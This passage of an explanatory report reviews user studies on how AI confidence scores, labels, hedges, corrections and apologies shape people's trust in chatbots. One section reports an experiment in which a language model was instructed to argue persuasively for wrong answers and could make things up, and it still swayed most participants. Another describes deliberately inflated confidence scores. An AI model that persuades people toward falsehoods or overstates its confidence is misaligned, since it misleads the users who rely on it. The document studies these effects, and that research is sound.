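Mistrust also spread from one subject to another. In a further experiment, the questions were labelled as trivia or mathematics, and the system gave confidently wrong answers to only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. The participants' trust had some of what Lee and See call specificity, but more than half of the drop carried over to a subject in which the system had given no misleading answers. If a translation tool confidently mistranslates a legal term, its users may also become warier of its translations of recipes.

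### What the bets measure

Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of a bet as a proxy for trust in the system, but participants were betting on their own verdicts about whether each answer was correct. A participant who fully trusted the confidence scores would bet 10 cents that an answer with 25% confidence was wrong. This large bet against the answer would show great trust in the score. A small bet could mean doubt about the answer, the score, or one's own ability to interpret the score.

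The confidence an AI displays may also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence moves towards the AI's, and that this can continue after the AI is gone. Feedback on each decision weakened the effect, and players in the betting game received such feedback.

The "calibrated" answers in the game were also not calibrated in the usual sense. According to the published distributions, right answers had confidence spread evenly between 45% and 85%, with an average of 65%. Wrong answers had confidence between 20% and 55%, with an average of 37.5%. The overall average was therefore

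0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 37.5% ≈ 57%

which is 13 points below the system's accuracy of 70%. The mismatch at particular levels was larger. Every ordinary answer above 55% was right and every one below 45% was wrong, so a stated 60% really meant certainty. The expected calibration error comes to roughly 0.25. (The paper's appendix gives 0.29%, which fits these distributions only if it means 29%.) The experiment compares a system that is usually underconfident with one that is usually underconfident but has a short burst of confident errors.

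The scores discriminated very well between right and wrong answers, however. Their discrimination score was about 0.96, well above the 0.79 that semantic entropy reached in the tests described earlier. A perfect user would accept every answer with confidence of 45% or more, and would be mistaken only on wrong answers between 45% and 55%, which make up 0.3 × 10/35, or 8.6%, of all answers. That user would be right about 91% of the time. The control group had already reached that level, so the group with five bad answers had almost fully recovered its judgement by the end. With a weaker signal, people would probably take longer to relearn how to read it.

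The lower bets were not clearly a mistake either. About 26% of ordinary answers were right and had confidence of 70% or more. By question 15, a typical participant had seen two or three such answers, along with five wrong ones with scores at least as high. By question 60, the participant had seen about 14 right and five wrong, so about a quarter of the highest-scoring answers had been wrong. Nobody told participants that the bad run was over. Someone who cared only about average winnings should still have bet the full 10 cents, but someone who disliked losing had a reason to bet less.

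"Long-term" also means only a few minutes here. The whole session took 6.7 minutes on average, so the 45 questions after the bad answers took about five. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use a search engine in bursts, and that the gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. The game didn't test whether someone who returned the next day would still be cautious.

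### Relearning depends on seeing the right answers

A newer experiment used errors that stayed the same throughout. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge the AI only by its confidence. They said whether the AI was right, learned the answer immediately, and earned one cent for each correct judgement.

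Over 50 rounds, participants learned to correct for consistent miscalibration. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident one, it rose from 62% to 88%, and with ordinary confidence scores, from 62% to 86%. Participants in the overconfident condition accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. They had raised their threshold for believing the AI, the same correction that the recalibration curves in the previous section make mathematically.

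Participants had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy reached only 69% in that condition, and 44% of them never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. People seem to start out believing that higher confidence means a better answer, and many can't reverse that belief even with feedback. The betting game briefly had the same reversed pattern, when the highest confidence scores appeared on wrong answers.

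Li and Steyvers' AI was right half the time, and an ideal observer could have told whether an answer was right in 97% of cases, so the pattern participants had to learn was unusually clear. The experiment shows that people can relearn how to read confidence scores, but because the payment was the same in every round, it does not measure how much they would stake on their judgement.

Participants in both experiments also learned immediately whether each answer was right, feedback that few products can give. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without it. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue persuasively for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always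 right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they were persuaded 67% of the time by assistants that had been consistently right and 21% of the time by those that had been consistently wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so an assistant's past errors did not make participants harder to persuade. The loss of trust in the betting game depended on people finding out that the confident answers were wrong, and people who ask a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects usually aren't shown the correct answer.

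Feedback did not always protect people, either. In the first of the four experiments, with 123 students, the last conversation was about a question the participant had been unsure of. By then the assistant had been wrong in four conversations in a row, and participants had been given the correct answer after each one. It still persuaded 61% of them to switch answers, compared with about 40% expected by chance. These participants had noticed the assistant's errors, rating their frequency at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. The model was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and it was allowed to make things up, so the rates may not apply to an ordinary product.

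### Warning people about miscalibration

If users can't discover miscalibration on their own, a product could tell them about it. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants identified photographs as showing New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Everyone did ten practice photographs, filled in a questionnaire and then judged 30 more without feedback.

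In the first experiment, participants had no help in detecting miscalibration. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised how it was miscalibrated. Average trust on the questionnaire did not differ significantly between the three groups, but their behaviour did. The overconfident AI raised the rate of switching to wrong answers from 28% to 41%. The underconfident AI raised the rate of not switching to right answers from 73% to 83%, though this rate appears to include right answers that participants had already chosen themselves, which makes it look worse than it is. Advice from the well-calibrated AI improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

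In the second experiment, participants read a message before the practice round about whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned after each practice photograph whether their final decision was right, and at the end of practice how accurate the AI had been. This time, 74% of participants with the overconfident AI and 76% of those with the underconfident one recognised the miscalibration.

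Recognising it did not help them do better. For the overconfident AI:

| | Without support | With warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the overconfidence | 26% | 74% |
| Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Rate of switching to wrong answers | 41% | 32% |
| Rate of not switching to right answers | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Overreliance fell, underreliance rose, and the difference in accuracy could easily have been due to chance. The participants had good reason to trust the confidence scores less, but they also trusted the predictions less, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. With the underconfident AI, trust in the predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed.

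The wording of the messages may explain part of this. The message about overconfidence described an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was ten. A participant who subtracted 20 points from the average confidence score of 80% would have expected 60% accuracy and rejected too many predictions. The wording can't explain why the other group trusted the AI less. Their message described an AI that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which should have raised their opinion of its predictions. Perhaps they took poor self-assessment as a sign of general incompetence.

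The warning always came together with feedback, so the experiment can't show what the warning does alone. The table also compares two separately recruited groups. Still, the results favour recalibrating the number over telling users it is wrong. With the same kind of message and feedback, people with a well-calibrated AI gained 12.5 points.

### Can exaggerated confidence help?

An earlier study, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), seems to contradict these findings. It found that people made better decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Participants dated paintings, identified cities in photographs, detected sarcasm in online comments and guessed people's income levels from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could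 then move their mark. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and its unaltered advice was roughly calibrated.

The researchers collected thousands of these judgements and trained a small model to predict when people would change their answer, and by how much. People moved their mark only about half the time. The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. They used the same type of curve as Platt scaling, but fitted it to how people respond to the number instead of how often the advice is right. With both its parameters set to 1, the curve turns 60% into 80%, 70% into 86% and 90% into 96%. The fitted curve also added a large constant, so even weak advice appeared fairly confident.

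They tested the curve on 50 new people per task in the United States, and accuracy rose more with the exaggerated scores than with the original ones in nearly all tasks. In a further test in Britain, the advantage was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

Like Platt scaling, exaggerating confidence leaves discrimination unchanged. It helps by making people follow the advice more often, which improves their decisions when the advice is much more accurate than they are. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%. The benefit was larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez, 2023)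 cites several lines of evidence that people have difficulty judging from confidence values when to trust a prediction. If people give good advice too little weight, inflated confidence can offset that.

This also partly explains why Li and colleagues found the opposite, even though both studies used photographs of cities. In the earlier study, the advice about cities was 17 points more accurate than people alone. In the later one, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, so people had little to gain from following it more often. People who started at about 65% and gained 11.9 points with the well-calibrated AI would have ended near 77%, above the AI's own accuracy. They were contributing knowledge that the AI lacked, and an overconfident AI led them to disregard some of it.

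Dhuliawala and colleagues have another reply, which is that Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study effects over time, as the latter acknowledge. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's use of advice stayed the same, and they gave no feedback on individual questions, so participants had no chance to discover the exaggeration. With feedback, users might learn to discount the inflated scores, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, and the benefit would disappear. They might also lose trust in the advice itself, as happened after the warnings. These outcomes remain predictions, because no experiment here has given people advice much better than their own judgement, exaggerated its confidence, and then let them find out.

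Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users, and they do not recommend it for practical use. A language tool would also have to use one curve for everyone, so exaggerated confidence that helps a beginner follow good advice could persuade an expert to abandon a better answer.

### Corrections and apologies

After a chatbot makes a confident error, it can correct the error, apologise, or do both. People may like these responses and still rely too much or too little on the next answer.

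In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, participants received a correction from Drew, a webpage or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. All three corrections worked about equally well, reducing belief in the false claim by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale.

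Opinions of Drew differed more. People whom Drew had corrected rated its trustworthiness 5.6 out of 7, while the other two groups each rated it 4.8. Ratings of its expertise followed the same pattern. The differences were statistically significant in tests covering about 102 people.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damage to the credibility of the chatbot, Drew, but their study can't show whether self-correction prevented the damage or only reduced it. Participants rated Drew only at the end, and no group chatted with a Drew that made no errors, so we don't know how high the ratings would have been without the false claim.

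It is also unclear whether the higher ratings were deserved. Drew had made the same mistake in all three groups, and the researchers had scripted the correction. One participant said that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made its statements more trustworthy. That is reasonable if a chatbot corrects most of its own errors, but a language model may not detect an error it makes consistently. A user who has seen one correction might then take the lack of a correction as a sign that an answer is right. Sen and Lee did not measure whether participants relied on Drew's later claims.

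Sen and Lee found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more, but only when the correction came from Drew (a correlation of 0.38). They recommend building rapport to make corrections more effective. But rapport could also make the original error more convincing, and they cite research suggesting that social connection makes users more susceptible to misinformation.

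Apologies have received a different kind of test. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people scripted conversations in which a user named Alice pointed out a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had suggested stereotypically female careers, invented a research paper or given the wrong time for a booking. Participants chose between pairs of apologies:

- A *rote* apology was a bare "I'm sorry".
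- An *explanatory* apology gave the cause of the mistake, such as a mix-up over time zones.
- An *empathic* apology acknowledged its effect on the user, such as wasted time.

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall. They also preferred them when the system got a booking time wrong, but they preferred empathic apologies when it gave stereotyped advice. When it invented a paper, no preference was statistically clear. Among people who gave reasons for rejecting an explanatory apology, about 19% mentioned unnecessary information and 12% said that it sounded like an excuse or shifted the blame.

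These are preferences about someone else's conversation, and they show little about what people would do next. For example, the explanatory apology for the invented paper said that the chatbot generates answers from patterns in its training data, without checking them in real time, and then offered another reference. A reader who took the explanation seriously would look up the new reference too, but in the script Alice accepts it and says thank you. Readers could have liked the rote apology less and still been just as likely to check. Participants did say they would be less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after an invented source than after a wrong booking time, which suggests that the type of error matters as well as the apology.

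Research on robots has tracked trust over repeated failures. According to the review in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective ways to repair trust. But when a robot promised to do better and then failed again, trust fell further than when it had made no response. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as errors accumulate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the evidence on these strategies as mixed, and notes that in one experiment with repeated failures, none of them fully restored trust. Because the failures continued, trust may have had too little time to recover.

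Users who stop responding to apologies from a system that keeps making the same error are judging it correctly, because apologising has not made it more reliable. A chatbot also has no basis for promising to do better if the underlying model has not changed. Sen and Lee cite robot research in which showing people that the system had improved raised trust above its starting level, which no apology or promise did. For a language product, the equivalent would be telling users which kind of question the system had been getting wrong and how often it has answered those questions correctly since the fix.

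## Should confidence be shown as a number, a label or in words?

A product team with a usable confidence score still has to decide how to display it. It can print a number ("85% confident"), reduce the number to a label ("high confidence"), or have the model put its doubt into words ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."). Numbers keep the most detail. A label merges answers that differ in reliability, though this may cost little. Suppose a calibrated assistant answers 80 questions, 20 at each of four confidence levels:

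| Number | Label | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | High | 20 | 19 |
| 85% | High | 20 | 17 |
| 60% | Low | 20 | 12 |
| 40% | Low | 20 | 8 |

Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.78 with the numbers and 0.74 with the labels. The labels also don't show how often the answers in each group are right, which is 90% for "high" and 50% for "low". A user who takes "low confidence" to mean "probably wrong" would reject 20 right answers.

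### What users ask for

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied all three forms in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with people in the United States who already used AI. In March 2025 they interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 for an hour each. They showed them pictures of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects, with one confident reply and one doubtful one. Each picture showed the chatbot's confidence as percentages (85% and 30%), labels ("high" and "low"), or phrases such as "reliable sources agree" and "I can't confirm this information".

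All eight participants wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages because they seemed exact. Some objected that a percentage is vague unless the product explains where it comes from. Several thought a label was enough for a simple question but wanted a number for a complex or important one. One 17-year-old wanted to see 100% for anything about his health, which a calibrated system could rarely show.

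In May 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,000 adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Most considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%), financial planning (72%) or everyday questions (59%). Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources provided. They might still use a confidence display, since it takes less effort than asking for a rating, but saying that information is important is weak evidence that people will use it.

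### One answer, six displays

In June 2025 Warren and colleagues tested the displays on 5,151 adults. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's reply. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right reply and others a wrong one. The wrong physics reply multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong medical reply gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshot came in six versions:

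- the reply alone
- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the reply
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the reply was right, and then rated it again.

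Before they learned the answer, participants trusted the chatbot most when they saw labels, second most when they saw source icons and least when they saw percentages. Trust was significantly higher with labels and with icons than with percentages, but the differences were only 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the label group would report more trust than a random person from the percentage group about 54% of the time. No other difference in trust between versions was statistically significant, so none of the displays clearly raised or lowered trust compared with the reply alone.

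People can prefer a display that makes them more careful, so the low trust in percentages may not conflict with the interviews. The interviewees also compared several designs side by side, whereas participants in the experiment saw only one. The average for percentages combines people who saw 85% with people who saw 30%. If "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence", it could lower the average by making people warier of doubtful replies, which is what a confidence display is for. The result is therefore not evidence that labels lead to better decisions than percentages.

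The level of confidence shown affected participants' ratings only slightly. Across the four displays that expressed confidence, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence replies at 3.62, which is still above the midpoint of the scale. Whether the reply was correct made a difference of the same size.

Once participants knew whether the reply was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust. People who learned that the reply was right trusted the chatbot almost two standard deviations more than those who learned it was wrong. A confidence score estimates whether an answer is right, so it adds little once the user knows.

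The displays still had some effect on trust, which fell by 0.57 points on average after high-confidence replies and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. The effect of confidence depended on whether the reply was right. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident wrong answers damage trust more than hesitant right ones, and that cautious displays may be preferable. But users had also trusted high-confidence replies more at first, so part of the larger fall may be the loss of that extra trust.

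The experiment can't show how well these displays would work in a product. The researchers assigned both high and low confidence to right and wrong replies, so the displayed confidence contained no information about accuracy and participants lost nothing by ignoring it. They also had no decision to make and no chance to learn what the scores meant, unlike the participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment, who learned to correct miscalibrated scores over 50 rounds. The worded display always came with source icons, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of the icons.

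The topic also had a small effect, with participants rating medical replies as less accurate than the others. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays also had less influence on medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level for either perceived accuracy or changes in trust.

### Four readings of "85% confident"

The interviews revealed a problem that choosing a better format won't solve. People disagreed about what a confidence figure measures:

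| Reading of "85%" | What the user expects | What the user is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong | Check when an error would be costly |
| Share of the text that is right | About 15% of this answer is wrong | Look for the wrong part and keep the rest |
| Fidelity to the source | Most of the answer matches the source | Judge the source instead of the answer |
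| Result of a check | The system has already verified the answer | Skip checking |

The responses in the last column are mostly inferences from each reading, but Warren and colleagues themselves warn that the "already verified" reading leads people to check too little. One interviewee said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would assume it had double-checked and wouldn't check for herself.

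Suppose the labetalol reply with the wrong starting dose is marked "85% confident". A patient who reads this as the chance that the answer is right has good reason to look up the dose, because a 15% risk of a fivefold overdose is high. A patient who thinks it means 85% of the text is right might decide that the error is in the maximum dose and still trust the starting dose. If the patient thinks the figure measures how closely the answer matches its source, they may accept the dose because the source is a hospital website. A patient who believes the system has verified the answer has no reason to check anything.

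Several interviewees switched between interpretations of the number during the same interview, so a user's answer when asked once what it means may not predict how that user will interpret it later. Labels have the same ambiguity, since "high confidence" can refer to the answer, the text, the source or a check.

Warren and colleagues recommend telling users what a score represents and where it comes from. If the score applies to the whole answer, a product could write "About 85 of 100 answers with this score are right", which makes that clear without implying that anyone has checked the answer. A team can say this only after measuring accuracy on its own users' questions. The experiment did not test such wording.

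### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Words need interpreting too, and small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, though the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large for that.

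Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether it matters if an AI expresses uncertainty in the first person or impersonally. They asked 404 people in the United States to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth did not. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were right. One group saw the answers without hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", on a random half of the answers. A third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", also on half.

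| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures compared with no hedges, while impersonal ones made no significant difference on any. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges lead to more accurate decisions than impersonal ones.

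Participants' explanations suggest why the two kinds of hedge had different effects. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People in the impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information (52%, compared with 41%). "It's not clear" may therefore mislead users when the medical evidence is clear and only the model is unsure, because, unlike "I'm not sure", it doesn't attribute the doubt to the system.

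The hedges didn't make the AI useful in this test, since people without it were right most often. About 93% of their answers drew on their own internet searches, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never hedged. The AI was also wrong half the time, which makes it much less reliable than most products, so the experiment shows more about limiting the harm from a poor system than about getting the most from a good one.

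### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence display, so readers have to judge from the text whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. The researchers obtained each model's confidence in its answers from its token probabilities, then had the model explain the answers. Participants saw the explanation but not the confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

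The researchers also had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their actual confidence. They then analysed only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match at 65% confidence or below, and "sure" counted as a match above 75%.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error** | | | |
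| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers of matched explanations | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers of matched explanations | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the ordinary explanations could barely tell them apart. Wording the explanations to match the model's confidence closed about a third of this gap between model and reader for PaLM 2, half for GPT-4o and two thirds for GPT-3.5.

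Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They selected questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. GPT-4o was right on 85% of the larger sample of trivia questions, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated how well it did on the selected ones. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

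The gain from matched wording comes from a simulation, not from a product in use. The researchers also chose the cut-offs with the same data they used to measure the gain, which inflates the result. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried (discrimination 0.65, calibration error 0.20) was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them judge. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short ones, and a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Average discrimination across the three models was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. A hedge may therefore have less effect when several paragraphs of explanation follow it. This might help explain why people agreed with more than 70% of the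 hedged answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where each hedge was followed by a full reply with linked sources.

Asking a model to explain its doubt can also produce bad reasons. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, so they must have the same velocity afterwards. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain why it was unsure of this correct answer, it wrote in one version that the carts might be moving in different directions, and it ended another by choosing a wrong option. A product could avoid this by having the model rewrite its original explanation in a more cautious or more confident tone. In a further experiment with 81 people, this approach produced similar improvements in readers' judgement.

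Matched wording improved participants' judgement, but it did not make their final answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Confidence information can show users which answers to doubt, but they need another source of knowledge to correct the errors.

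### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also set general rules for how their models should express uncertainty. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its public Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. One value, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is organised around values because models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

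This principle counts against explaining an answer confidently when the model has little confidence in it, and against routinely hedging an answer that the model almost always gets right, because that overstates its doubt. It doesn't settle the wording for cases in between, such as the voter's registration deadline, where seven of ten samples gave the same date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the spec's new examples for having obvious answers that give little guidance on difficult cases. Product teams still have to test whether readers understand the model's wording as intended.

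### The cost of hedging everything

Adding "I'm not sure" to every answer can't help users choose which answers to check, just like the constant "80%" in the first section. It can also make users reject correct answers.

Results from Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of this cost, because their hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike. In an exploratory analysis, they compared how accurate people were on hedged and unhedged answers:

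| | Without hedge | With hedge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person, AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 points |
| First-person, AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 points |
| Impersonal, AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 points |
| Impersonal, AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 points |

Suppose these effects stayed the same for a system that is wrong on a share e of its answers. Hedging without regard to accuracy would then change people's accuracy by:

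first-person hedges: 8.4e − 3.0(1 − e)

impersonal hedges: 15.2e − 11.7(1 − e)

The first expression is zero at an error rate e of about 26%, and the second at about 43%. Below those rates, hedging would do more harm than good. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time, first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal ones by about 9. These estimates are rough, because the study had eight questions and people might respond differently to hedges from a system they know to be reliable. The researchers also hedged only half of the answers, so their results don't show whether people would stop noticing hedges that appear on every answer.

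If people responded as strongly as in *Relying on the Unreliable*, they would reject far more right answers. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and introduces every answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A user who relied on 4% of the answers would accept about three right ones and one wrong one, and would reject 77 right answers to avoid 19 errors.

Hedges can be much more useful when they appear on the answers that users should doubt. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a human telling an AI which puzzle pieces to place. When participants saw the AI's original messages but not the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge only when the placement was wrong. Participants then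 accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. Some of this improvement came from the descriptions rather than the hedges.

In a real product, no one knows in advance which answers are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which had a discrimination of only about 0.55, participants followed the hedges without making better decisions. They warn that badly targeted hedges can do more harm than good. A team should therefore measure how well its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones before turning them into words.

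### When lower trust is a success

A well-placed low-confidence signal should reduce trust in the answer it accompanies. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the AI, but the people who saw them answered more accurately. Their reluctance was justified because the AI was right only half the time. Impersonal hedges scored highest on willingness to use the AI (3.36), so a team choosing a design by that measure would have picked them. But people who saw impersonal hedges answered correctly less often than those who saw first-person ones (67.9% against 72.8%).

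Lower trust is a failure if it spreads equally to answers that deserve trust. Take the assistant from the start of this section, with 40 high-confidence answers, of which 36 are right, and 40 low-confidence answers, of which 20 are right. Suppose a user accepts 80% of all answers before the team adds labels. Afterwards, overall acceptance falls to 60%, which could happen in two ways:

| | Right answers accepted (of 56) | Wrong answers accepted (of 24) |
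|---|---|---|
| Before labels: 80% of all answers | 44.8 | 19.2 |
| After labels: 80% of "high" and 40% of "low" | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| After labels: 60% of both | 33.6 | 14.4 |

Overall acceptance falls by the same amount for both users, but the one who responds to the labels accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the one who becomes warier of every answer. Even the user who responds to the labels loses eight right answers, so the benefit depends on whether that user checks the doubtful answers or discards them.

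Hedging some answers seems to have made Kim and colleagues' participants more cautious about wrong answers that had no hedge, with no sign that it made them reject right ones. When an unhedged answer was right, people in the first-person group were correct 92.2% of the time, compared with 88.5% in the group that saw no hedges. When an unhedged answer was wrong, the figures were 43.6% and 33.0%. These estimates come from separate analyses, and the differences may be due to chance. In the experiments by Li, Yang and colleagues, warnings about overconfidence had a less selective effect, since people accepted fewer wrong predictions but also rejected more right ones.

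## Does it help to mark the doubtful parts of an answer?

A label or hedge on a whole answer can tell users to be careful, but not where to look. Suppose the voter asks how to register and gets an answer with five claims: the deadline, the minimum age, the form to fill in, and the office's address and opening hours. The system is 60% sure of the deadline and 99% sure of everything else. Another answer also makes five claims, and the system is 90% sure of each. If errors are independent, the two compare as follows:

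| | One doubtful claim | Five slightly doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in a claim | 91% | 90% |
| Chance that all five are right | 58% | 59% |
| The same chance after the user has looked up the least certain claim | 96% | 66% |

A single score would be almost the same for both answers, whether it showed the average or the chance that everything is right. But a reader could remove almost all the doubt about the first answer with one check, and would need five checks to do the same for the second.

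Products can show this difference by marking parts of the answer. The smallest practical unit is the word, which software can shade by its probability, so that a doubtful "12" in "12 October" is dark red and the words around it are pale. Software can also colour whole phrases or claims, often according to how well a source supports them. If the model reasoned its way to the answer, the software can score each step separately. Marking smaller units locates the doubt more precisely but puts more marks on the page.

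### Words, steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three levels of detail in an experiment with 192 people in the United States, none of whom worked in medicine. Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. Everyone read the same text, but one group saw no sign of uncertainty and the other three each saw a different display:

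- For the *whole answer*, a red bar showed the uncertainty that the model stated when asked.
- For *reasoning steps*, a diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- For *words*, red shading was darker on less probable words. Participants could point at a word to see its score, and use a slider to hide the fainter shading.

| | No display | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
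|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
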